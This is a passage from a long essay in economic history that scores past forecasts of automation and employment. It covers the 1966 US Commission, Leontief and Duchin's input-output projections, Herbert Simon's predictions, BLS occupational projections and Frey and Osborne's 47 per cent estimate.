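Nine years earlier, in 1955, Walter Reuther, the car workers' leader to whom Wiener had written, gave a joint committee of Congress much the same warning, that automation could bring mass unemployment. Time's *Automation* reported that he cited an engine-block line on which 41 workers did what had once taken 117. But the subcommittee that ran the hearings predicted, in the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), that automation would directly involve only a small fraction of workers. It expected more new jobs to come from services related to the machines' products, such as repairing televisions and cars, than from building the machines. Services did absorb most of the new workers, but the subcommittee was wrong in the long run to include finance workers and shipping clerks among those whom automation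 would hardly affect.

One witness at those hearings was John Diebold, a consultant whose 1952 book *Automation* gave the word its modern meaning. Diebold argued that a firm automates by redesigning its whole process, and often its product, around the new controls, not just by adding a few machines. Such redesign is slow, and according to The American Interest, he rejected the idea that computers would quickly sweep through every sector. He also complained that critics argued from anecdotes because nobody had good figures on how far automation had spread. His judgement about adoption was sound, but some of his other forecasts were less so. He expected videophones to be commonplace by 1969, took weather control for granted, and thought a three-day working week quite possible in the longer run.

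Unlike Wiener, the management writer Peter Drucker predicted in 1954 that the new technology would not make labour superfluous and would need "tremendous numbers of highly skilled and highly trained men" (quoted in Levy and Murnane, *The New Division of Labor*, 2004). He was right about the direction, as professional and technical workers rose from 6.6 per cent of American employment in 1947 to 12.2 per cent in 1964 and about 15 per cent in 1975.

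Drucker also thought that a lack of trained people would be the main limit on the spread of the machines, but this prediction fared less well. A severe shortage should raise the pay of educated workers relative to others. Yet in 1979, 25 years later, a thirty-year-old man with a bachelor's degree earned only 17 per cent more than one with a high school diploma. The gap had passed 50 per cent by the early 2000s, so any shortage came late.

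### The 1966 Commission

Congress responded to the scare in August 1964 by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its fourteen members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and, later, Thomas Watson of IBM. In its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission described the view that a glut of productivity would soon make paid work obsolete and wrote, "We dissent from this view."

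The Commission's case was mostly arithmetic. Unemployment holds steady when output grows at a rate equal to the growth in output per hour plus the growth in the labour force, minus the yearly fall in hours per worker. The Commission put these at about 2.8, 1.9 and 0.3 to 0.4 per cent for the coming decade, so the economy would have to grow by more than 4 per cent a year to keep unemployment from rising. From 1953 to 1960 output had grown by only 2.4 per cent a year. Growth 0.4 points faster would have prevented the rise in unemployment that had caused alarm. After 1960 growth averaged about 4.5 per cent, and unemployment fell from 5.6 per cent to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965.

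The committee of 1964 accepted that more spending would create jobs, but its members doubted that anyone could raise spending fast enough and thought that machines had made unskilled workers unemployable. The tax cut of early 1964 tested both beliefs. During 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, and from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent among college graduates. If machines had made the least educated unemployable, the extra demand should not have helped them find work.

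The Vietnam War makes the test less clear, because military orders also reduced unemployment, and the committee had argued that military and space spending was hiding the true problem. But unemployment was still only 4.9 per cent in 1973, when defence took a much smaller share of national output than in 1964.

Accounts of the episode often credit the Commission with a survey of the 36 largest industries. The figures came from the Labor Department. According to the preface to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technological Trends in Major American Industries* (1966), the Bureau had issued the original study in 1964 for a different body, the President's Advisory Committee on Labor-Management Policy, and now extended it to 40 industries. Bell summarised the results in The New York Review of Books in August 1965:

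- In 16 of the 36 industries, computerization was unlikely in the coming decade.
- Six could use computers, but only in their offices.
- Fourteen might use them to control production, and eight of those, such as oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanized.

The survey's adoption forecast was better than the committee's. The history of the industrial robot fits the survey's forecast. General Motors installed a robot in 1961, but labour was plentiful, other manufacturers balked at the cost, and the American robot industry fizzled. The survey had little value as a guide beyond ten years, since computers eventually reached practically every industry on its list.

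The Commission limited its forecast to ten years because it concluded that almost anything likely to matter by 1975 must already be visible in commercial development. A study it had ordered of twenty major innovations found that the average time from discovery to commercial launch was 37 years in the early twentieth century and 14 years after 1945. New products then needed perhaps five more years to make a large economic difference. The microprocessor is the hardest case for the Commission's conclusion, but it fits, because the first commercial one went on sale in 1971 and its big effects on work came after 1975.

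The Commission also published projections for 1975, which the Bureau had calculated from the Commission's assumptions. The government's payroll survey shows how accurate they were.

| Payroll jobs, millions | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual 1975 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 17.3 | 19.7 | 18.3 | +8% |
| Construction | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 | +19% |
| Trade | 12.1 | 16.2 | 17.1 | −5% |
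| Services | 8.6 | 12.3 | 13.9 | −12% |
| Government | 9.6 | 14.8 | 14.7 | 0% |
| All non-farm jobs | 58.2 | 75.9 | 76.9 | −1% |

A forecast that repeated the growth of the previous eleven years would have given about 67.6 million non-farm jobs, 12 per cent too few. The Commission came closer mainly because it counted the children of the post-war baby boom who were about to start work, which the earlier trend did not reflect. Their numbers were already known.

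The Commission's unemployment forecast was poor by comparison. It assumed a rate of 3 per cent in 1975, and the actual rate was 8.5 per cent. Total employment, at 85.8 million, was still close to the projected 88.7 million because more people joined the labour force than expected. The Commission had written that if unemployment crept up, it would be the fault of public policy, not technology, a claim that no rise in unemployment could count against.

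Wassily Leontief, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, reviewed the volume for The New York Review of Books in December 1966 and objected that the Commission had defined the problem so that its own remedy had to work. He said the Commission had not asked what would happen if government spending raised wages and prices before it created jobs. In 1975 the United States had both 8.5 per cent unemployment and about 9 per cent inflation. Leontief also thought the real issue was how income would be divided between workers and the owners of machines, and he compared workers to the horses that tractors had replaced.

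The two sides proposed fairly similar remedies despite their quarrel. The Commission, too, recommended a guaranteed minimum family income, along with public jobs for people who could not find other work.

### The microelectronics wave

Fear of mass unemployment returned in Europe at the end of the 1970s, after the microprocessor had made computing cheap. In 1978 two French government finance inspectors, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, estimated in *The Computerization of Society*, a report to President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, that new systems could save up to 30 per cent of the staff in banking and insurance over ten years. They may well have been right about what the systems could do, but the estimate failed as a forecast of jobs, because French banks kept their staffing roughly level through the 1980s while handling far more business. French unemployment did rise, from about 5 per cent in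 1978 to about 9 per cent a decade later. Computers are a poor explanation for that rise, because the rate in the United States, which used computers more heavily, fell from 6.1 to 5.5 per cent over the same years.

*The Collapse of Work* (1979), by the British trade union leaders Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman, is usually quoted as forecasting the loss of about five million jobs over twenty-five years. That figure is second-hand, but British employment rose from about 25 million in 1979 to about 28 million in 2003, so the forecast's exact wording hardly matters. Someone scoring it in 1984, when unemployment was near 12 per cent after a deep recession, would probably have judged it correct, but by 2003 the rate had fallen to 5 per cent.

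Leontief returned to the question in the 1980s with Faye Duchin, this time with a model. An input-output model starts from a table of what each industry must buy from every other industry, and how much labour of each kind it needs, to make one unit of its product. The calculation then runs in three steps:

1. Fix a "bill of goods", meaning the cars, meals, hospital care and so on that the country will want in a future year.
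2. Work back through the table to find how much every industry must produce to deliver it, including the steel for the cars and the coal for the steel.
3. Multiply each industry's output by its labour needs and add up.

Leontief and Duchin projected how many workers the American economy would need in 1990 and 2000, first with unchanged technology and then with computers, robots and office machines spreading at different speeds. In the fast scenario, the economy would need over 11 million fewer workers in 1990 (8.5 per cent) and over 20 million fewer in 2000 (11.7 per cent) than with unchanged technology.

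The 20 million was how many fewer workers the economy would need in 2000 with automation than with frozen technology, though people often repeat it as a forecast of lost jobs. If 20 million is 11.7 per cent of the total, the economy would have needed about 170 million workers with frozen technology and about 150 million with automation. Only 137 million Americans had jobs that year, so the study's own figures implied plenty of work.

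The scenario can't be scored as a prediction, because its result holds only for the quantities of goods and services it assumed. American output per hour grew by about 1.8 per cent a year from 1980 to 2000, so an average unit of output took about 30 per cent less labour by the end. That saving came from every source of productivity growth, including better schooling and bigger machines, while the scenario covered only some new technologies, so the comparison is rough. But the economy absorbed a much larger labour saving than the one that alarmed readers in the 1980s. Employment still grew by more than 37 million, mainly because the quantity of things people wanted, which the model held fixed, rose enough for output to nearly double.

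The more accurate forecasts of this wave attracted less notice. In 1984 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment studied robots and computer-controlled factories in *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*. It expected fewer manufacturing jobs but not necessarily significant national unemployment "during this decade or even the next". From 1984 to 1999, factory employment fell slightly, while unemployment fell from 7.5 to 4.2 per cent. In 1987 a panel of the National Academies went further in *Technology and Employment*, arguing that the country had to adopt new technology rapidly to keep jobs and wages growing.

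### Rifkin and the end of work

Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995) argued that factories had hired the workers machines displaced from farms, and services had hired those displaced from factories, but that machines were now displacing workers in all three sectors at once. Rifkin saw only one new sector, a knowledge elite, and wrote that it could absorb no more than "a fraction of the hundreds of millions" who would lose their jobs over the next several decades.

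Thirty years after the last of these predictions, there was still no mass unemployment in the United States. American employment rose from 125 million in 1995 to 137 million in 2000 and more than 160 million by the mid-2020s, and unemployment was still low in late 2026. Worldwide, the number of people in work has grown by roughly a billion. The average American work week was as long in 2012 as in 1980, so employers were not dividing a shrinking amount of work among more people.

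Rifkin wrongly treated services as a single sector that was running out of room for more workers. Levy and Murnane describe how computers cut some service jobs, such as telephone order-taking, while employers hired more managers, doctors, teachers and technicians at the higher end of the pay scale and more janitors, security guards and cafeteria workers at the lower end.

If labour-saving machines caused mass unemployment, as these forecasts assumed, unemployment should be highest when productivity grows fastest. In post-war America the reverse was closer to the truth. Productivity grew quickly in the 1960s and unemployment fell. It grew slowly from 1973 to 1995, when unemployment was generally high, then sped up in the late 1990s, just after Rifkin's book appeared, as unemployment dropped to 4 per cent. This is strong evidence against reading high unemployment as a sign of rapid automation,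 as the committee did in 1964, though it doesn't prove that fast productivity growth creates jobs, because booms raise both.

### What came partly true

Wessel (2015), in *A century of the Monthly Labor Review*, says flatly that the doomsayers of 1964 were wrong. That is fair for total employment, but several of the changes they feared did happen on a smaller scale or to particular groups.

Manufacturing provided more than a quarter of American payroll jobs in 1964, 13 per cent in 2000 and under 9 per cent in 2010. For most of that time the share fell because other employment grew, but between 2000 and 2010 the number of factory jobs dropped by a third, from about 17 million to under 12 million. The clerical share of jobs fell too. In their fast scenario, Leontief and Duchin projected that it would fall from 17.8 per cent in 1978 to 11.4 per cent in 2000. The actual share in 2000 was about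 14 per cent by the government's somewhat different definition, so they were right about the direction but overestimated the speed. More than half of working Americans had blue-collar or clerical jobs in 1970, and less than 40 per cent did by 2004.

Middle-income pay stagnated, with ordinary workers' real hourly wages lower in 2013 than in 1973. The committee's worry about people giving up on work was also partly borne out. The share of all adults in the labour force rose from 59 per cent in 1964 to 67 per cent in 2000 because women took jobs, but men's participation fell. Wessel notes that 15 per cent of American men aged 25 to 54 were not working in the spring of 2015, most of whom the unemployment rate does not count.

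How much of this was due to machines is a separate, long-running dispute. Ben Seligman, who signed the 1964 memorandum, cited a government estimate that technology had eliminated over a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. Commentary's *Automation and the State* reports that others disputed the estimate at the time. Bell blamed the loss of textile jobs on young families spending more on their homes than on clothes, and the loss of coal jobs on competition from oil and gas. After the 1970s, the competing explanation was foreign trade. The American Interest argues that politicians blamed Japan and then China because that was easier, although economists had evidence of automation's effect.

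The dispute lasts because the usual method cannot separate the jobs lost to trade from those lost to machines. Employment in an industry equals its output divided by output per worker, so an analyst can split any fall in jobs into a part due to lower output and a part due to higher productivity. But imports can also raise productivity by closing the least efficient factories, and, as the demand elasticity shows, higher productivity can raise output as well as cut the labour needed for it.

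Computers also make it easier to move work abroad. Levy and Murnane describe a repairman who arrived at a suburban house in 2003 with an incomplete address. He blamed his company's call centre, which he believed had just moved from India to Costa Rica, but speech-recognition software had taken the order. An American operator had lost the job either way, and even the repairman, who relied on the new system, could not tell whether offshoring or automation was the cause.

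## Scoring Herbert Simon's forecasts of machine ability and of jobs

Unlike the committee of 1964, which expected computers to leave millions without work, the American social scientist Herbert Simon expected people to stay employed even after computers became able to do every job. Simon helped found artificial intelligence and later won the Nobel Prize in economics. Between 1957 and 1960 he made forecasts about both machine ability and jobs. Because he made both sets with the same knowledge of computers, differences in talent or information can't explain why one set fared so much better than the other.

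### What computers would be able to do

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

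Their evidence was a handful of recent programs, described in a passage that Conversable Economist quotes. One had learned to tell the letter O from A. Another, by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. Others played checkers fairly well, designed small electric motors and composed music in the style of Palestrina. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few".

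Conversable Economist's version of the psychology prediction stops at "qualitative statements", which would make it almost certain to come true, since psychologists state most of their theories in words. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote the prediction at greater length, and the additional words make it a bold claim.

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers date it to 1956, 1960 or 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early AI forecasts, dates it to 1960. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* uses 1965, the year the book *The Shape of Automation* reprinted Simon's earlier work. The 1956 date may come from confusion with the Pittsburgh speech, which a chess player quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* also dates a year too early. The deadline was therefore 1980, but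 the forecast failed whichever of the three dates is used.

| Claim | Deadline | When it came true | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov | False |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 on a lenient reading, 2026 on a strict one | False |
| Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable value | 1967 | No agreed date | Unscorable |
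| Most psychological theories are programs or concern programs | 1967 | Not yet | False |
| Machines match the brain's problem-solving | 1970 | Arguably the 2020s | False |
| Machines can do any work a person can do | 1980 | Not yet | False |
| Machines can perform every human function in an organization | Well before 1985 | Not yet | False |

Simon missed all six deadlines that can be scored, so a forecaster who always answered "not by then" would have been right on all six.

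The theorem forecast has the widest range of defensible fulfillment dates. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question open since the 1930s. But people had posed the question, and few mathematicians would call it a major one. Two results reported in 2026 leave no such doubt. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported OpenAI's computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, an answer to the long-open Navier–Stokes problem. Simon and Newell were right that computers would prove an important theorem, but it took almost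 seven times as long as they predicted.

Simon judged his forecasts more kindly. According to Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), he told an interviewer in 1994 that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four. That factor gives 1997, the year Deep Blue won, which was still three years away. Either Simon predicted the year correctly or Langlois, writing later, adjusted the remark. The theorem prediction had not come true either, since by 1994 no program had met even the lenient reading of it.

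### Why people would still have jobs

Simon made his careful forecast in a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", written for a volume marking the tenth anniversary of his business school at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. He looked 25 years ahead, to 1985. The essay also contains two of the failed claims in the table, those about the brain's problem-solving and about human functions in organizations. Simon saw no conflict between these claims and his careful forecast, because he thought that what machines could do "says nothing of how we shall use them".

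His argument starts from comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better at everything. He supposed that computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Firms would then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers were faster at both jobs.

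For example, an office might have one spare hour of computer time, with 1,000 ledger entries and 100 letters to process. A clerk can process one entry or one letter an hour.

- If the computer does the ledgers, clerks spend 100 hours on the letters.
- If the computer does the letters, clerks spend 1,000 hours on the ledgers.

The office saves 900 hours of labour by leaving the letters to people, who are a hundred times slower at them.

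Simon thought machines had the smallest lead in tasks that required people to sense, think and move about in surroundings that nobody had simplified first. In his view, one could cope with an unpredictable environment either by building something flexible enough to handle it or by simplifying the environment. Langlois illustrates the choice with the American West. Explorers crossed rough country on foot, using the flexibility of the human body, but railway companies levelled the ground and laid track so that a fast, inflexible machine could cross it. Simplifying is worthwhile when there is a lot of traffic, and people keep the work that is too varied or too rare to justify simplifying the environment.

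Simon concluded from this that people would move out of routine factory and office work and into maintaining machines, designing products and organizations, and serving other people face to face. He expected less need for bosses to supervise and suggested that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen". He said he was confident that personal service would grow but much less confident about which occupations would provide it. Langlois adds that this depends on which services a firm can redesign cheaply. The automat, a restaurant that sold food from coin-operated compartments, failed to replace waiters.

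Simon's conclusion depends on computer time being scarce, which is why the clerks in the example keep the letters. Suppose an extra hour of computer time, enough to write 100 letters, costs $200 and a clerk earns $1.50 an hour. Clerks can write the same letters for $150, so the office still hires them. If the price of computer time falls to $50, they keep the work only by accepting less than 50 cents an hour. Comparative advantage ensures that there is always something people are relatively best at, but it doesn't ensure that the work pays enough to live on. Leontief's comparison of workers to horses concerned this gap. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but they could no longer earn their feed.

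### How the job forecasts fared

Simon was right that computers would not cause mass unemployment. Unemployment was 7.2 per cent in 1985, up from 5.5 per cent in 1960 but far below its level in the Depression.

His forecast of the mix of jobs did less well by its deadline. The Labor Department changed its occupational categories in 1983, so the table below stops at 1980. The fourth column projects the average yearly change from 1947 to 1960 forward to 1980.

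| Share of employed Americans, % | 1947 | 1960 | Trend extended to 1980 | Actual 1980 | Simon's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar | 40.7 | 36.6 | 30.3 | 31.7 | Down: right |
| Clerical | 12.4 | 14.8 | 18.5 | 18.6 | Down: wrong |
| Service occupations | 10.4 | 12.2 | 15.0 | 13.3 | Up: right |

Service occupations only roughly match Simon's face-to-face work, since they include janitors and leave out teachers. Still, the trend correctly predicted all three directions and came within 0.1 points of the actual figure for clerical work, where Simon was wrong.

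After 1980 the clerical share fell, as Simon's theory had predicted, instead of continuing to rise. By 2000 it was about 14 per cent, while another twenty years of the old trend would have taken it to 22. When clerical work was still growing, Simon had given a reason to expect it to shrink, which extending the trend could not have done, but his forecast was about twenty years early.

The favourable verdicts on Simon rest on this longer view. Langlois thinks the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well". Levy and Murnane wrote in 2004 that Simon would have won any prize for foretelling the future, and judged him "largely right". *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (Levy and Murnane, 2005) compares American occupations in 1969 and 1999. Total employment grew by 56 million, or 70 per cent. The blue-collar and clerical shares shrank, while those of service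 workers, sales staff, technicians, professionals and managers grew. That matches Simon's forecast closely, but 1999 is fourteen years past his deadline. Levy and Murnane also attribute the shift to foreign trade, offshoring, the growing share of women in work and rising education, among other causes, none of which depends on comparative advantage between people and machines.

### Why one set of forecasts did better

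Simon's job forecast required him only to rank tasks by how large the machines' lead over people would be. If the computer in the office example were ten times slower at everything, it should still do ledgers first. Misjudging the pace of progress equally for all tasks doesn't change the ranking, but it does make a dated forecast wrong. Simon got much of the ranking right. He thought engineers were "much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs" than the brain, and machines did master chess and algebra long before they could tidy a room.

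Simon's better understanding of economics than of computers does not fully explain the difference, because he also got incomes wrong. In *The Shape of Automation* he expected the average American family to have an income of $28,000, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century. The actual average in 2000 was about $12,400 in the same dollars. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes a mocking review by the economist Robert Heilbroner, who said that such incomes would run into a ceiling on what people wanted to buy. Heilbroner was right to doubt the figure but gave the wrong reason. Simon had assumed growth of 3 per cent a year, and growth slowed after 1973 without any sign that people had run out of wants. When Simon gave a number and a date, he was usually too optimistic, about incomes as well as machines.

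Simon also had weak evidence for the pace of progress. Myers, in *The Impact of Computers on Management*, treats the Pittsburgh speech as an extrapolation of the rapid advances of the 1950s, which gave Simon only a few years of progress to go on. He had helped write some of the programs, which may have made them look more promising to him. Some people less involved in the work had doubts at the time. The chess player who recalled the speech had seen the articles on Newell, Simon and Shaw's chess program, and he laughed at the prediction because he knew too much about chess. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said that pattern recognition and judgement were unusually difficult for computers and might require a different design. Muehlhauser thinks that a careful analyst who spent more than forty hours on the subject would probably have come closer to Shannon's view than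 to Simon's.

The comparison still overrates Simon's job forecasts, because they mostly had to get only the direction of change right, while his forecasts about machines had to come true by a given year. Tossing a coin would get three directions right one time in eight, and anyone who looked at the trend in 1960 could have done well on blue-collar and service work.

Events did not test the theory itself either. Simon argued that people would keep their jobs even when machines could do everything, but machines could not do everything in 1985 or 1999. Levy and Murnane explain the shift in jobs mainly by the tasks computers could not do at all because nobody could write down the rules for them. On their account, people kept cleaning buildings because no machine could do the work, not because machines were more useful elsewhere.

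Hindsight also shaped the favourable verdicts. Levy and Murnane had largely finished their own work when they came across Simon's essay, so they did not take their conclusions from it. But they praised it because it agreed with them, and a fair success rate for Simon must also count the forecasts about work that later economists had no reason to quote.

The verdicts on Simon's forecasts are also old. Simon ranked flexible problem-solving among the work that people would keep longest, and in 2005 Levy and Murnane listed writing a legal brief among the tasks that could not be reduced to rules, but language models now draft legal briefs.

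## Scoring predictions for particular occupations

Simon's job forecasts are still known partly because later economists had a reason to quote them. The projections of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) aren't selected this way, because BLS publishes them for every occupation on a schedule and later checks most of them against the outcome. Economists have also made a rare comparison of how well these projections, theories about which jobs machines can do, and simple rules such as "nothing changes" performed on the same occupations over the same years.

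### How BLS projects an occupation

BLS looks about ten years ahead. Before 1960 its staff relied mainly on informed judgement, according to Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*. Today they use a chain of calculations, which Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, describes:

1. Project the population, the share of people in the labour force and total output, assuming full employment in the target year.
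2. Divide the output among industries, using expected consumer demand, exports and imports.
3. Multiply each industry's output by the labour it needs per unit, which gives its employment.
4. Apply each industry's staffing pattern, meaning the share of its workers in each occupation, and add up across industries.

Suppose the airlines employ 500,000 people, of whom 13.9 per cent (the actual share in 2019), or 69,500, are ticket agents. If BLS expects the industry's employment to grow by 10 per cent and assumes no change in the staffing pattern, it projects 76,450 agents. If it expects the same growth but also expects online booking to cut the agents' share to 11 per cent, it projects 60,500, a fall of 13 per cent.

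BLS's forecast of how automation will affect a particular occupation therefore depends mostly on the staffing pattern. BLS studies new technologies and adjusts the patterns for them, but it describes these adjustments as conservative, made only "where there is convincing evidence for a change".

### BLS against a rule that nothing changes

BLS is poor at projecting the total number of jobs, because it assumes full employment and so cannot allow for the business cycle. It projected average growth of 10.1 per cent for 2008–18, but found that actual growth was 6.7 per cent after a slow recovery from recession. Its projected totals for 2006–16 and 2014–24 were off by even more, in opposite directions.

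BLS scores its occupational projections on shares of total employment to set aside the effects of the business cycle. It compares them with a naive model, which BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* defines as holding every occupation's share fixed for ten years. The error is the sum of the gaps between projected and actual shares, in percentage points. Half of that sum is the percentage of workers projected to be in the wrong occupation, because each misplaced worker is counted twice, as missing from one occupation and as surplus in another.

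| | 2006–16 | 2014–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Average job growth: projected | 10.4% | 6.5% |
| Average job growth: actual | 3.6% | 12.9% |
| Summed error in shares: BLS | 14.5 | 19.6 |
| Summed error in shares: naive model | 15.8 | 21.1 |
| Occupations where BLS was closer | 461 | 475 |
| Occupations where the naive model was closer | 298 | 345 |

BLS narrowly beat the naive model both times. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 reports that BLS put 9.8 per cent of workers in the wrong occupation, compared with 10.6 per cent for the naive model. In an economy of about 170 million jobs, BLS placed roughly 1.3 million more workers correctly.

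Much of BLS's advantage over the naive model came from slow shifts that had been under way for decades. BLS missed health practitioners' 2024 share by 0.04 percentage points, while the naive model missed it by 0.55. BLS also did much better on factory and office work. Both forecasts missed the share of managers by more than two points.

BLS also reports that it got the direction of change right for 86 per cent of occupational groups from 2014 to 2024. But 18 of the 22 major groups grew, so a forecaster who predicted growth for every group would have been right about 82 per cent of them. The evaluation of 2006–16 shows the same weakness more clearly. BLS correctly predicted growth or decline for 78 per cent of occupations, but its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for that decade found that the agency picked out those growing faster than the economy only 57 per cent of the time. For 2008–18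 the figure was 52 per cent, about the same as chance.

Older projections were no more precise. For 1988 to 2000, BLS sorted occupations into six categories, ranging from growth much faster than average to decline. By BLS's count, 87 of 338 occupations ended up in the projected category and another 100 in an adjacent one. That puts 55 per cent within one category, compared with between a third and a half for someone picking categories at random. Twelve occupations ended up at the opposite extreme from the one projected. BLS expected the number of secretaries outside law and medicine to grow by 385,000, but it fell by 59,000. BLS attributes the fall to better office technology and to managers doing more of their own routine work.

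### Trends against judgement

BLS tests its industry projections against a trend fitted to the previous ten years, but it tests its occupational projections against an assumption of no change, which is easier to beat. Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, applied the trend test to the occupational projections BLS published in August 1981.

Their rule extended the 1972 to 1980 growth rate of each broad group's share of employment to 1989. If a group had gone from 9 to 10 per cent of workers in those eight years, another nine years at the same rate would take it to about 11.3 per cent. They then rescaled the shares to add up to 100 per cent. They also tried a regression that estimated each trend while allowing for the effect of unemployment on the mix of jobs.

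| Method | Average error for 12 groups, 1980–89 |
|---|---|
| BLS projection | 13.3% |
| Every group grows at the same rate | 13.6% |
| Regression on trend and unemployment | 8.4% |
| Simple trend | 6.5% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) did barely better than assuming that all occupations would grow at the same rate, and both methods based on past trends did much better. BLS had expected managerial jobs to grow by 20 per cent from 1978 to 1990, but they grew by 57 per cent by 1989. It had expected the number of machine operators to rise by 14 per cent, but it fell by 10 per cent. In general, BLS underestimated the growth of skilled work and overestimated that of unskilled work.

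The cause was a change of method. In the 1970s BLS extended trends in staffing patterns, adjusting them where it had a reason to. Its errors were 59 per cent smaller than those of the equal-growth rule for 1966–75 and 45 per cent smaller for the 1970s. Around 1980 it switched to a new survey of employers, which had only one round of data for most industries. With no trends to extend, it assumed that most patterns would stay the same. Staff could still change a pattern on their own judgement, but they regarded a big change as "going out on a limb".

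The simple trend also benefited from luck. Unemployment was 7.2 per cent in 1980, and recessions raise the share of white-collar workers because factories lay people off first. Ending the trend in 1980 therefore exaggerated the growth of professional work, which then happened to speed up. Bishop and Carter preferred the regression in principle, although it did worse. Neither method predicted the slowdown in clerical jobs, which Simon had predicted twenty years too early. Businesses had bought only about 600,000 microcomputers by 1980, so the data showed almost no sign of it.

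The test covers one decade and only twelve broad groups, whose trends are smoother than those of single occupations. A much longer record gives a similar result. The economist Maxim Massenkoff used language models to turn 80 years of BLS's mostly verbal job outlooks into numbers. The Indicator from Planet Money's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026) reports that occupations with outlooks in the top third grew by an average of 57 per cent over two decades, compared with 12 per cent for those in the bottom third. The outlooks were therefore informative, but Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025) quotes Massenkoff's finding that they were "not that much better" than assuming that each job would keep growing as it had over the previous decade.

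The reasoning behind the outlooks was often good. In 1974 BLS wrote that large shopping centres would reduce deliveries and so hold back demand for truck drivers. In 1963 it expected supersonic airliners to slow the hiring of pilots, which was a sensible deduction, but few such airliners ever entered service.

### The theory of routine work

A theory can predict better than extending past trends if it shows in advance which trends will change direction. The most influential candidate is the routine-task theory, which the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published in 2003. They called a task routine if a programmer could write down the rules for doing it. Sorting jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is mainly mental or physical gives four kinds of job.

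| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Bookkeeping, filing: computers replace workers | Research, management: computers make workers more productive |
| Manual | Assembly, machine operation: machines replace workers | Cleaning, caring: little direct effect |

Routine jobs tend to be in the middle of the pay scale, so the theory implied job polarization, in which well-paid and badly paid work both grow at the expense of the middle. The prediction that routine work would shrink held up. Production workers fell from 8.2 to 6.1 per cent of the US workforce between 2000 and 2019, and the share in office support also fell considerably. But both shares were already falling in 2003, so extrapolating the trend would have given the same prediction.

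The other half has done less well lately. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) find that the American labour market is no longer polarizing, since both low-paid and middle-paid occupations have lost ground to highly paid ones. Part of this fits the theory, because economists usually class sales work as routine, and retail sales employment fell by 25 per cent in a decade. But growth in low-paid service jobs also stalled, which does not follow from the theory.

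### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford argued in 2013 that the routine-task theory was out of date, because a computer that learns from examples can do a task even if nobody can write down the rules. They therefore needed a new way to rank jobs. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) describes Frey and Osborne's procedure.

1. Frey and Osborne chose 70 occupations that they felt confident about. With a group of machine-learning experts at a workshop in Oxford, they marked each one as fully automatable or not, by looking over its official job description. They marked 37 as automatable.
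2. They picked nine job characteristics to stand for three "bottlenecks" that machines would find hard: handling objects in awkward places, creativity, and social skill. The figures came from O*NET, the Labor Department's database of what each occupation involves.
3. They trained a classifier, a program that learned from the 70 marked occupations how the nine characteristics related to the marks. They then used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
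4. They called any occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more "high risk" and counted everyone in it. These occupations held 47 per cent of American workers in 2010.

The classifier reproduced the experts' marks well, but nothing in the procedure checked whether the marks were right. Coelli and Borland found some of them hard to believe. The experts marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff and advising firms on their systems. The experts also had to assume that the necessary data would be available. But twelve of the thirteen non-routine cognitive occupations they marked as automatable rated average or above for gathering information, so in many cases the data would have to come from the workers they had counted as replaceable.

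Frey and Osborne also counted dexterity as a bottleneck that would make jobs safer from automation, but Atalay notes that across their 702 occupations, jobs that needed more dexterity had higher automation scores.

### Why the OECD's figure was 9 per cent

In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that only 9 per cent of jobs in 21 member countries were at high risk of automation. They started from Frey and Osborne's own scores, but got a lower figure because they assessed individual workers rather than whole occupations.

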